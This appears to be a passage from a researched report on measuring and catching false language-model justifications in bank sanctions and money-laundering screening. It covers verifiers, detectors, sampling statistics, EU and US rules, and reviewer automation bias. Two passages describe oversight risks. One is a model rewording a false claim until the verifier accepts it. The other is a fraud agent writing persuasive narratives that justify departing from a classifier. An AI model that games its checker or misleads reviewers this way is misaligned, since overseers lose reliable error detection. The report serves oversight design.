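On the full test, the combined system accepted 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones. At these rates, if a bank checked 1,000 claims, of which 50 were unsupported, the system would catch about 39 of the 50 but also flag about 172 supported claims, so fewer than one in five of its warnings would be correct. Only about 1.4% of the claims it accepted would be unsupported, compared with 5% before the check.

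Longer texts produce more false alarms. Saxena and colleagues tested their checker on a financial advice system that made about 27 claims per answer. Even if every claim in such an answer were correct, a verifier with the combined system's false-alarm rate would flag about five. In that study, a language model judged 12.6% of 23,093 claims to be unsupported, but the researchers did not compare its verdicts with human ones, so many of those claims may have been false alarms.

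Scores on LLM-AggreFact have barely risen. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) report that a larger version of MiniCheck reached 77.4%, only two points below the best current systems. Flaws in the test may be part of the reason. Seo and colleagues examined 1,749 examples, most of them from the same datasets, and found that 9.1% were ambiguous and 6.7% had the wrong label. After they removed or corrected these, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth place among nine models. Scores also vary with the kind of text. The combined system ranged from 60% on one dataset to 91% on another, so a bank has to test a verifier on its own justifications.

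### Where verifiers go wrong

A verifier may make the same mistake as the model that wrote the justification. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Using a different type of model as the verifier may not prevent this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared decision models with language models at grading work against written criteria, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

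A second model can still find errors that the first one misses. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that a Claude model had written. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Even the mixed pair missed more than four in ten errors, and the material was very different from compliance files, so the results may not carry over to them.

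Agreement between verifiers is more useful for accepting claims than these results suggest. Hobbs and Hinson's two decision models confidently accepted the same 5,911 claims, and 98.7% of those were supported. About 78% of all claims in the test were supported, so agreement added considerable information, though it settled only a fifth of the claims.

Long documents are harder to check. The combined system's balanced accuracy was 81.0% for sources under 200 words and 77.4% for those of 800 words or more, and the decision models' accuracy fell further. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) reports the same pattern in a test on US company filings. A bank can give the verifier the cited passage and the paragraphs around it instead of the whole file. On long news articles, the combined system caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its decision models caught 21. Part of the gain came from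 checking the summaries one sentence at a time, which is another reason to split a justification into claims.

Verifiers are particularly weak on numbers. Rao and colleagues turned school mathematics problems into 2,634 claims, half of them true, and MiniCheck judged 51.3% correctly, barely better than chance. Extra training on arithmetic and science raised their own small model's score only to 61.0%. Guo and colleagues found that their detector, designed for financial figures, caught 71.4% of wrong values that were within 5% of the right one. More than half of its false alarms involved words such as "approximately".

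Small verifiers also tend to accept a claim that repeats the words of its source. Rao and colleagues found this in their own model, which also made errors over negation, time and facts spread across several sentences. A sentence such as "prosecutors dropped the charges before a court could convict him" contains most of the words in the false claim that a court convicted him.

Even people disagree about whether a source supports a claim that it only implies. *OpenFActScore* notes that the method assumes nobody could dispute whether a source supports a statement. Seo and colleagues had two people review each of the 344 examples where models had most plausibly contradicted the official label, and at first the pairs agreed on only 52.4% of them. The most common kind of ambiguity came from incomplete or indirect information in the document, for instance when a claim gave a person's full name and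 the document didn't. In screening, a missing full name could leave it unclear whether the alert concerns the customer.

### Two detectors tested on finance

Some detectors use the model's behaviour to estimate whether an answer is false, instead of comparing each claim with a source. Two recent papers tested this approach on financial material.

Researchers at the bank BNY asked a model the same question ten times and measured how much its answers differed in meaning, since a model that is guessing often gives different answers. They combined this measure with the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) compared 13 ways of using such signals on seven datasets and four models. They withheld no answers to get their results. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen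 hallucinated answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Detectors trained on both signals came first or joint first in 11 of 26 comparisons. On questions about finance and law, the best of them scored 0.763 with GPT-4.1-mini. The data most like adverse media were 171 synthetic texts with deliberately similar names, covering money-laundering penalties, mergers and regulatory cases. Results were worse on these texts, where the best AUROC of any method was 0.611 with GPT-4.1-mini and 0.750 with GPT-5.4. In 99% of the hallucinated cases, all ten summaries had the same meaning, so the basic measure of disagreement detected nothing. GPT-4.1, rather than people, labelled which summaries contained hallucinations.

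Pawar and colleagues also measured how many hallucinations the detectors caught when allowed false alarms on 1% to 15% of sound answers. On these texts, raising the limit from 5% to 15% hardly increased the number caught. If a model consistently confuses two people named Peter Lindqvist, such a detector will rate it as confident. The method is meant for tasks without a trusted source to compare against, but a screening team has the article.

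In *Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance*, Singha (2025) claims to cut the hallucination rate by 92%. The method measures how much ten answers from GPT-3.5 differ and how much more probable the answer becomes when the model is given the evidence. Singha took 100 questions about company filings and earnings calls, each with a correct answer, and created a false version of each answer by changing a number, swapping a name, reversing a statement or adding a fact. This produced 200 answers, half of them deliberately false.

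The 92% reduction in false answers applies only after the method has withheld 70% of the answers. Two of the 60 answers it kept were false (3.3%), compared with 43.3% of the 60 kept by a method that used only disagreement. That comparison method performed at chance level, so the 92% is mostly an improvement over picking answers at random. About 42 of the 140 answers that the first method withheld must have been correct.

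When the method withheld 10% of the answers, 44.4% of the rest were false, against 51.1% for the comparison method. No detector could have done better than 44.4%, because 100 of the 200 answers were false and withholding 20 can remove at most 20 of those. That share of false answers was artificial, so we can't use the 92% to predict what would happen in a bank where, say, 5% of claims are false.

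Singha describes the work as a controlled study and lists its limits. One feature of the method penalises contradictions with the evidence, and some of the false answers were created by adding such contradictions, so the test may overstate how well the method works. The method also needs word probabilities, which some providers don't supply. With a Claude model that lacked them, AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.59. Each answer takes 12 requests to the model and costs about one cent. The withheld cases would cost a bank more, since reviewers would have to handle 70% of the alerts themselves.

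### Leaving less to check

A bank can also restrict what the model writes, so that fewer claims need an uncertain judgment.

The simplest restriction is to have the model fill in fixed fields. For a court case, it chooses "investigated", "charged", "convicted", "acquitted", "charges dropped" or "unknown" instead of writing a free description. Code can then compare the fields with the decision, and nobody has to split the text into claims. However, the model can still choose the wrong value. The bank also has to design the options, and some cases won't fit them, such as a settlement without an admission of guilt.

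Software can also write the sentences itself by inserting values from the case data into a template. It won't turn $2.4 million into $24 million unless the data are wrong, but developers must anticipate every kind of case. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) describes a template for money-laundering reports written for alerts based on particular payments. When an alert was based on an overall indicator instead, the template produced "The alert rests on 0 related payment(s)". The developers then wrote separate wording for such alerts.

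Having a language model write the text from the data is less reliable. In *SCAFDS*, Uddin (2026) had GPT-4o write suspicious activity reports from the output of a fraud detection system, using synthetic data. Only 57.7% of the values in fields such as amounts, dates and bank identifiers were correct, although software could have copied them directly. Uddin also reports that 60% of the statements were traceable to a number in the system's output. This figure is a poor measure of the reports' quality because it averages 30%, 50% and 100% for three kinds of evidence, and those percentages depend largely on the chosen thresholds.

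Another option is to require a quotation for every claim taken from an article. To write "convicted", the model would have to quote a sentence in support, and if the article said only "charged", the reviewer would see that word beside the claim. Exact matching against the article would catch an invented quotation. However, quotations make the justification longer and can't prove that a search found nothing. If the article is in Swedish, the reviewer also needs a translation, which may contain errors.

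The last option is to have the model rewrite a claim after it fails a check. Guo and colleagues did this for financial questions, with separate checks for six types of claim. On one dataset, 3.6% of the claims in their system's answers were unsupported or contradicted, compared with 11.3% for GPT-4o with the same retrieval. When the system didn't sort claims by type, the rate doubled to 7.2%. The system cost about $0.003 per question and nearly always finished within four seconds.

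Rewriting also introduces errors. Of 300 rewritten claims, 93.2% followed from the evidence, but 4.1% contained a new mistake. If a model rewrote five claims and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one new mistake would be about 19%.

Guo and colleagues therefore regenerate the whole answer when three or more claims fail. They also offer a mode that removes failed claims without replacing them. In this mode, the share of unsupported claims stayed the same, but the share of correct answers fell from 71.2% to 63.8% because some answers lost necessary information. That loss matters less in screening, where an investigator can find the missing information. A bank would thus usually do better to mark the failed claim and escalate the alert than to regenerate the answer.

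If a bank allows rewriting, it should limit the number of attempts and keep the first version. When a model rewrites a false claim until the verifier accepts it, the claim may still be false, only worded in a way that the verifier fails to flag.

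## How can a firm measure its own error rate?

A firm can estimate how often its model's justifications are wrong by having people check a sample of them against their sources. Published error rates are no substitute, because the firm's customers, policy and news sources differ from those in the tests. The estimate depends on what the graders count as an error, which cases they check and how many. An automated verifier can check far more claims than people can, but its mistakes distort the count, and correcting for them takes a lot of human work.

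### What to count

Suppose that 98% of a model's claims are supported and each justification has ten claims. If the errors are independent, the share of justifications with at least one unsupported claim is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

Errors usually aren't independent, since a model that misreads one article may make several false claims about it. With the same 98% of claims supported, the share of justifications containing an error could be as low as 2%, if a few were wrong from start to finish, or as high as 20%, if none had more than one error. The firm should therefore count both unsupported claims and justifications that contain at least one.

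The measured error rate can also depend on the scoring rule. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (Caillaut, Qader and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions about financial documents. A language model labelled each claim in the answers as supported, contradicted, unsupported or ambiguous, and the ambiguous label included partly supported claims. The faithfulness score counts ambiguous claims as successes, so if 85 of 100 claims were supported, 8 ambiguous and 7 unsupported, the score would be 93%. A bank would probably want to count the 8 as errors, because a partly supported claim can still contain a false accusation. For example, if an article mentions only fraud, the claim "Prosecutors charged Lindqvist with fraud and forgery" is partly supported, but the accusation of forgery is false.

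A firm should count severe errors separately. It could define an error as severe if it would change the decision or if it wrongly links someone to a crime or a sanction. Suppose 1,000 justifications contain 36 trivial errors, such as misspelt towns, and 4 severe ones. If a new prompt halves the trivial errors and doubles the severe ones, the total falls from 40 to 26 even though the justifications have become more dangerous.

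### How many cases to check

If graders find no errors in a sample, the true error rate may still be above zero. When a share p of justifications is wrong, the chance that n independent ones are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n on the true rate, with 95% confidence. The bound is therefore about 1% after 300 cases without errors, and lowering it to 0.1% requires about 3,000 cases without errors.

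| Errors found | Upper bound after 300 cases | Upper bound after 3,000 cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.26% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 0.35% |

A test on a small sample can also reject a good model. If a bank requires zero errors in 300 cases, it will reject a model with a true error rate of 0.5% nearly four times in five. Testing more cases and allowing a few errors separates good models from bad ones more reliably.

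These bounds assume independent cases. If graders check 3,000 claims from 300 justifications, they learn less than they would from 3,000 unrelated claims. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares reviews of 82 scientific papers, handles this problem by resampling whole papers. A bank can resample whole justifications in the same way. Software draws 300 justifications at random from the 300 in the sample, allowing repeats, and recalculates the error rate. After thousands of such draws, the middle 95% of the results give the margin of error.

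Running the same case repeatedly doesn't enlarge the sample either, but it does show how much the model's answers vary. The Australian law firm Allens runs every question in its legal benchmark three times to check for this variation.

### Cleared alerts and rare matches

Huyut recommends that banks draw their human review samples from cleared alerts, because these usually get no second look. A bank that also wants to know how much time false escalations waste needs a separate sample of escalated alerts.

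The bank has to weight the two results by the number of alerts in each group when it combines them. Suppose a model clears 9,000 alerts and escalates 1,000, and that 1% of the cleared alerts and 6% of the escalated ones have a faulty justification. The overall rate is 1.5%, but pooling 300 cases from each group without weighting would give 3.5%.

Even a large sample of cleared alerts gives a poor estimate of how many matches were missed, because true matches are so rare. At TikTok Pay, only 156 of 11,846 cases were true matches, so a random sample of 300 cases would contain about four. If graders checked 300 cleared alerts and found no false clears, almost 1% of all cleared alerts could still be false clears. That would be nearly 120 missed matches, or about three quarters of all the true matches.

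A firm can seed the test with cases whose right answer it knows. If it includes 300 listed people and the model escalates them all, the model's miss rate on such cases is probably below 1%. Supervisors already test name-matching software this way. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, found that firms' systems identified the sanctioned party in 90% of alerts with an exact name but only 75% of those with a variant, according to the trade publication A-Team Insight. Some systems excluded names that had only one word or contained digits, and others couldn't handle very long names. Several companies' results also fell sharply when Finland's supervisor, FIN-FSA, modified the names in a similar test.

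The seeded cases should cover each known weakness, and the bank should report results for each one separately, because an overall error rate can hide a weakness such as one model's trouble with small date-of-birth discrepancies in Huyut's test. To test justifications, the bank can add an article about a namesake of a different age, a later report of an acquittal, or an alert that no policy clause covers.

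Invented cases are tidier than real ones. In a research note on synthetic money-laundering data, the FCA (2026) lists balancing realism and privacy as one of the difficulties. The law firm TLT takes the note to mean that firms must still test their systems on real cases. A bank therefore needs invented cases to measure how often the model misses a match, and real ones to see what its ordinary justifications are like.

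### Correcting for an imperfect verifier

Verifiers make mistakes, although using one to check every claim seems to solve the problem of sample size. In one of Caillaut and colleagues' examples, the document gave two amounts for a company's cash flow, $5,641 and $9,108, without saying which year each was for. One model gave the first amount, which was also the reference answer, and the verifier scored its faithfulness at 0.20. Another model gave the second amount in a full sentence and scored 1.00. The researchers point out that the document supported both answers equally well.

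Suppose a verifier checks 10,000 claims, of which 5% are unsupported. It catches 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupported claims | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Supported claims | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

The verifier flags 13.5% of the claims, so a bank that took this as its error rate would overstate the problem by a factor of 2.7, even though the verifier missed 100 unsupported claims. The flags come from two groups:

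flag rate = true rate × catch rate + (1 − true rate) × false-flag rate

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flag rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate) = (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 5%

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in the same form and notes that it assumes a verifier better than random guessing. The bank also needs the catch rate and the false-flag rate, which it can measure by running the verifier on human-labelled claims. The mathematical analysis in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) assumes that these labelled claims are independent of the ones whose error rate the bank wants to estimate.

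The most important assumption is that the verifier behaves the same way on both sets. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the share of unsupported claims can differ between the sets, so a bank can add extra ones to the labelled set to measure the catch rate. But if the added errors are easier to spot than natural ones, the measured catch rate will be too high. A small change in the false-flag rate distorts the estimate even more. If the false-flag rate is 12% and the bank assumes 10%, the formula gives an error rate of 7.7% instead of 5%.

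### When checking by hand is more precise

The correction also adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues' formula for the margin of error, without its adjustments for small samples, is

1.96 × √(f(1 − f)/n + t²c(1 − c)/m₁ + (1 − t)²w(1 − w)/m₀) / (c − w)

Here t is the true rate, f the flag rate, c the catch rate and w the false-flag rate. The verifier checks n claims, and people label m₁ unsupported claims and m₀ supported claims.

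Suppose the bank in the example labels 1,000 randomly chosen claims and finds 50 unsupported. If it uses these labels to correct the verifier's count of 10,000 claims, the margin of error is about 2.9 percentage points. If it ignores the verifier and reports that 50 of 1,000 claims were unsupported, the margin is 1.4 points. Using the verifier makes the estimate less precise because nearly all the uncertainty in the corrected estimate comes from the verifier's false-flag rate.

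The correction typically doesn't beat hand-checking when errors are rare. Lee and colleagues' analysis implies that if a verifier is right 90% of the time on both kinds of claims, the correction beats hand-checking only when between 17% and 83% of claims are unsupported. If 5% are unsupported, the verifier would have to be right about 96% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on comparisons of chatbot answers was accurate enough, although one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

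Another method, PPI++, starts from the rate that people found and uses the verifier only to adjust it. If the hand-checked sample has a higher share of flagged claims than the full set, PPI++ lowers the estimate slightly. In the example, using PPI++ would reduce the margin from 1.4 to about 1.2 points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that PPI++ performs better than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the verifier is weak. However, Lee and colleagues show that methods of this type become biased if the hand-checked claims are not typical of the rest, so the bank has to choose them at random.

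No formula helps if the automatic check never flags anything. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human review found 23 distinct defects. The language model acting as judge had often detected such problems. In a later set of 220 conversations, it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, but the software that passed or failed each conversation never used them. The scoring form also lacked a category for mistakes in the order itself, so the judge filed 113 of 114 such notes under "brand voice". A bank should plant a few errors to check that flags reach somebody, and its form needs categories such as "wrong person" and "omitted outcome".

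### Graders and human analysts

All these calculations treat the human labels as correct. To check this, two people should grade the same justifications separately and a third should settle their disagreements. The percentage of agreement alone is misleading when errors are rare. If two graders each called a random 5% of claims unsupported, without reading anything, they would agree on 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

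kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Graders who agree on 95% of the claims in this example have a kappa of only 0.47, which is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If kappa is low, the bank should rewrite the scoring rules with examples before it grades the full sample. Graders can also report errors that aren't there. In another batch, Zhang and colleagues had a second reviewer try to refute each suspected problem, and only 85 of 147 were confirmed.

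A bank also needs to know how often its own analysts make mistakes, since a model with a 3% error rate would be an improvement if analysts' justifications were wrong 6% of the time. It can't find this out by treating the analysts' past decisions as the right answers, because every analyst mistake that the model avoided would then count as a model error. Caillaut and colleagues had a similar problem with their test data, where their judge rated all six models' answers 14 to 21 points more faithful to the documents than the reference answers.

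To compare the model's error rate with that of analysts, a bank should have both work on the same alerts and write in the same format, and the graders shouldn't know who wrote each justification. The bank would need about 1,100 justifications each from the analysts and the model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 2% and 4%, though somewhat fewer may be enough if both review the same alerts.

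### Retesting after a change

A test result applies only to the system the bank tested. A new model, prompt, news source, search setting or policy can change the error rate. A provider may also update a model even when the bank changes nothing, so the bank should repeat a smaller test at regular intervals.

Changing the model also affects the verifier's accuracy. Fiedler had the same judges grade two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, the catch rate minus the false-flag rate was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. The correction divides by this difference, so reusing figures from the old model can badly distort the new estimate. Using one set of figures for both of Fiedler's models made the better one look worse, and the margin of error was small enough to make that result look certain. The bank therefore has to label new claims whenever it changes the model.

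*Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (Naik, Dintakurthi and Wang, 2026) proposes that every new model or prompt pass a series of checks before release, including human grading, fixed rules and several language models as judges. Each check logs the versions of the model, prompt, policy and judge so that the bank can trace what changed. When the judges disagree, a person decides, and the case joins the next test set. The published measurements mainly cover speed, so it is unclear how many errors these checks catch.

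A firm should reuse some test cases so that results are comparable over time, and add new ones to each test. If all the cases are reused, staff may adjust the prompt until it works only on those cases.

### A test plan

A bank could run the following test before it lets a model clear alerts. The numbers are starting points.

1. Write down what counts as an error, what makes it severe and which results the model must achieve. Do this before anyone sees the results.
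2. Create 300 seeded listed persons and 300 innocent namesakes, with articles and later outcomes where the model screens news. Run a simple rule on them first, since a rule of this kind exposed the faulty dates in Huyut's data.
3. Run the model on recent real alerts without letting it affect any customer. Draw 300 that it cleared and 300 that it escalated at random.
4. Have analysts review the same 600 alerts, and mix their justifications with the model's.
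5. Have two people grade every justification separately, claim by claim, and search for omitted facts. A third person settles disagreements.
6. Report missed matches, false escalations, unsupported claims, faulty justifications and severe errors separately, each with its margin of error. Count unreadable replies too. Huyut dropped one model after the pilot because only 59.3% of its replies contained a readable decision.
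7. Repeat the test after every significant change, with some new cases.

Most of the cost is grading. Human experts at TikTok Pay needed 12 minutes per case. At that rate, two graders who each grade all 1,200 justifications from steps 3 and 4 will spend about 480 hours in total. A bank that can't spare that much time could grade fewer escalated alerts and keep the full sample of cleared ones.

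## What do the rules require, and do human reviewers catch false justifications?

From July 2027, European Union law will require a person to take a meaningful part in many decisions that screening models help to make. In the United States, a bank can be liable for dealing with a sanctioned person even if a model made the mistake, but the main guidance on managing models does not cover language models. Both approaches rely on reviewers to notice wrong justifications, and no public experiment appears to have measured how often compliance staff do. Experiments in other fields have found that people often accept a machine's wrong advice, particularly when correcting it takes extra effort.

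### The European anti-money-laundering regulation

The most specific rule is the European Union's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024), part of a new anti-money-laundering regulation. It lets banks and other regulated firms make decisions with automated systems, including AI, on three conditions:

- The system uses only data that the firm obtained through its customer checks.
- A person intervenes meaningfully, "to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness" of the decision, when the firm accepts, refuses or keeps a customer, carries out or refuses a one-off transaction, or increases or reduces its checks on somebody.
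- The customer can obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it.

The third condition does not cover reports of suspicion that the firm sends to the authorities, so customers can't use it to find out whether the firm has reported them.

Article 76 does not define meaningful intervention, but the stated purpose gives some guidance. An employee who reads only the model's justification can judge whether it is coherent, but needs the sources to judge whether it is accurate. On this reading, approving the Lindqvist escalation without opening the news article would not be meaningful intervention.

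The list of decisions covers false escalations more clearly than false clears. It plainly includes refusing to open an account for Lindqvist, but it may not include closing an alert about an existing customer's payments. The bank could argue that it had decided nothing about the relationship when it closed the alert. A supervisor could reply that the bank had decided to maintain the relationship.

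The first condition could be a problem for models that write from memory. If a model describes a customer as sanctioned based on its training data, it has arguably used information that the bank never collected. Courts have not ruled on this because the regulation does not apply yet.

Article 76 also requires information about criminal offences to come from reliable sources, to be accurate and up to date, and not to lead to biased or discriminatory decisions. Firms must have procedures that distinguish "between allegations, investigations, proceedings and convictions". The Lindqvist justification described a charge as a conviction and left out the dropped charges, errors of the kind these rules address. Since the duty is to have procedures, one such mistake would not necessarily break the law. But a bank whose form has no field for the stage of a court case would find it hard to show that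 it complies.

### The right to an explanation

The law firm Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information* (2025) summarises Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). People have the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, unless a contract makes it necessary, the law authorises it or they explicitly consent. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU held that an automated credit score can fall under this rule if it significantly influences a decision such as a loan approval. By analogy, if a bank's staff nearly always refuse the applicants that a model escalates, the model's output could count as the decision, even though an employee signs it.

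A second judgment, in case C-203/22, concerns what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, but it may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

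The words "actually applied" matter because a justification can be accurate without giving the model's real reasons. Sound reasons that a model wrote after the fact might not satisfy Article 22. However, the judgment is about credit, and courts may interpret the separate right to an explanation in the anti-money-laundering regulation differently.

Regulators can impose heavy fines when human review is missing. According to *Automated decisions in KYC* (2026), an article by the software vendor Meelo, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million on 21 August 2026 for deactivating drivers' accounts through automated decisions without real human intervention.

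### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act will probably add few requirements for screening. Its strictest duties apply to uses that it classifies as high-risk, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) place anti-money-laundering systems outside the creditworthiness category unless they also serve to assess creditworthiness. A bank that built a single system to screen applicants and score their credit could therefore bring it under the strict rules.

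The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) date from May 2026 and are not yet final. Even a final version would not bind the courts because, as the draft acknowledges, only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, also moved the starting date of the high-risk duties, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation also softened a duty that applies to screening models as well. Firms previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, and now have to take measures to help them develop that understanding.

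The AI Act contains its own right to an explanation, which the website Tech Policy Press discusses alongside the GDPR's. The AI Act's right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, so a screened customer would normally have to rely on the GDPR or, from July 2027, on Article 76.

### Sanctions liability and model guidance in the United States

Under US sanctions law, OFAC can impose a civil penalty on a firm that deals with a listed person even if the firm did not know who the person was. A bank therefore can't escape liability by showing that a model cleared the alert, though OFAC considers the quality of the firm's compliance programme when it sets a penalty. Huyut notes that Turkish law, like FATF's standards, requires sanctions to take effect without delay.

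Since March 2025, Treasury regulations have required firms to keep records of transactions subject to sanctions rules for ten years instead of five. The rule does not mention prompts or drafts, but a bank that may have to explain a clearance ten years later would be wise to keep the justification, the documents the model received and the version of the model.

On 17 April, *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, announced new guidance from the three federal banking agencies on how banks should test and monitor their models. It withdrew the 2011 guidance and a 2021 statement on models in anti-money-laundering systems. The new guidance excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks in several steps on their own. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving".

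The guidance also excludes simple deterministic rules. In Huyut's sanctions test, it would have covered neither the rule that compared dates of birth nor the language models. It would still cover a conventional statistical detector that raises monitoring alerts.

The guidance is not enforceable even where it applies, and the OCC states that failure to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. But KPMG (2026) says criticism will follow when insufficient risk management is linked to unsafe practices or violations of law. A bank that let a model clear a sanctioned person could meet that condition.

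US regulators have expectations for language models but have not yet made them specific. According to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said on 1 May that she expected other risk-management and governance practices to support the adoption of generative and agentic AI. The Financial Express, citing unnamed sources, reported in mid-2026 that US regulators were asking banks how they used AI but were not yet prescriptive. The agencies also planned a formal request for information.

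Pape (2026) reported in September, in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, that the federal agencies had "spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance", while state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite.

Supervisors elsewhere have addressed false output more directly. In August 2024 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority told banks to keep a human in control during early use of generative AI with customers, so that the output is accurate and not misleading. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, lists hallucination among the risks of generative AI in its 2026 oversight report. Neither document sets an acceptable error rate.

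| Text | Binding? | Status in December 2026 | Effect on screening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU anti-money-laundering regulation, Article 76 | Yes | Applies from July 2027 | Human intervention, explanation and challenge |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | In force | Limits on fully automated decisions |
| AI Act, high-risk duties for uses such as credit scoring | Yes | Apply from 2 December 2027 | Probably none, unless the system also assesses creditworthiness |
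| European Commission's guidelines on high-risk AI | No | Draft of May 2026 | Place anti-money-laundering systems outside the creditworthiness category |
| US sanctions regulations | Yes | In force | Liability for false clears, and ten years of records |
| US model-risk guidance | No | Issued in April 2026 | Excludes language models |

### Why reviewers may stop checking

Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders and industry observers are starting to worry about inattentive workers missing the mistakes of models that are usually right. The article reports this concern but does not measure how many mistakes workers miss. Karataev (2026), in the opinion article *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, argues that success in compliance work increasingly depends on recognising when not to trust machine-generated intelligence.

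It is reasonable to worry that reviewers will approve a model's decisions without reading them. If the model is right 98% of the time, someone who handles 50 alerts a day would meet about one mistake a day, and checking the other 49 would seem like a waste of time. A reviewer who approves everything unread will also be right 98% of the time, so a bank can't tell from the accuracy of its final decisions whether the reviewers contributed anything.

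Automation bias is excessive reliance on automated output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that identifies two kinds of resulting mistakes. In errors of commission, people follow wrong advice, as a reviewer would by approving the statement that Lindqvist "was convicted". In errors of omission, they overlook a problem that the system did not flag, such as the absence of the 2021 article about the dropped charges.

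*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military, which traced the problem to how people divide their attention. If that is right, giving reviewers fewer alerts may help more than telling them to be careful.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data using suggestions, some of which were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion labelled as coming from an AI system when correcting it took extra effort. Those with a more favourable attitude towards AI also corrected fewer mistakes.

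The participants were not compliance staff, but the finding about effort matters for designing a screening form. If a reviewer can approve a decision with one click but must write a new justification to overrule it, the form encourages agreement. A bank could require a short reason for either choice, or let the reviewer reject a single claim without rewriting the rest.

### Do explanations help people find mistakes?

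Research is mixed on whether justifications help reviewers spot wrong decisions. *Trusting the Tool* cites experiments in which explanations increased over-reliance on AI, and others in which they reduced it because checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the task alone. In screening, checking is much easier when the decisive sentence of the article appears next to the claim than when the justification is three fluent paragraphs and a link to a long court judgment.

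Some of the best evidence on professionals comes from medicine. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, who randomly assigned clinicians to different kinds of AI advice on written cases. Systematically biased advice made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. In another 2023 study, Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained significant errors. This study is closer to screening because its explanations were text.

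Reviewers may miss false justifications partly because the justifications are coherent. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites research in which people noticed the consistency of a language model's answers more readily than their correctness. A justification that misreports a charge as a conviction and then reasons sensibly from the conviction would be consistent despite the error.

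*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) raises a similar concern about a fraud-investigation AI agent that could depart from a classifier's verdict and write a narrative justifying this. The paper concludes that a coherent narrative created misplaced confidence and was not evidence of better judgment. It recommends measuring how much people rely on a model's output separately from how much they rely on its explanation. For example, a screening reviewer might correctly distrust the decision to escalate Lindqvist but still leave the invented conviction in his file.

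Professionals may do better than these results suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in or knowledge of their tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing realistic tasks from their own field found much weaker evidence of bias, and all four studies that found none were of this kind. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly.

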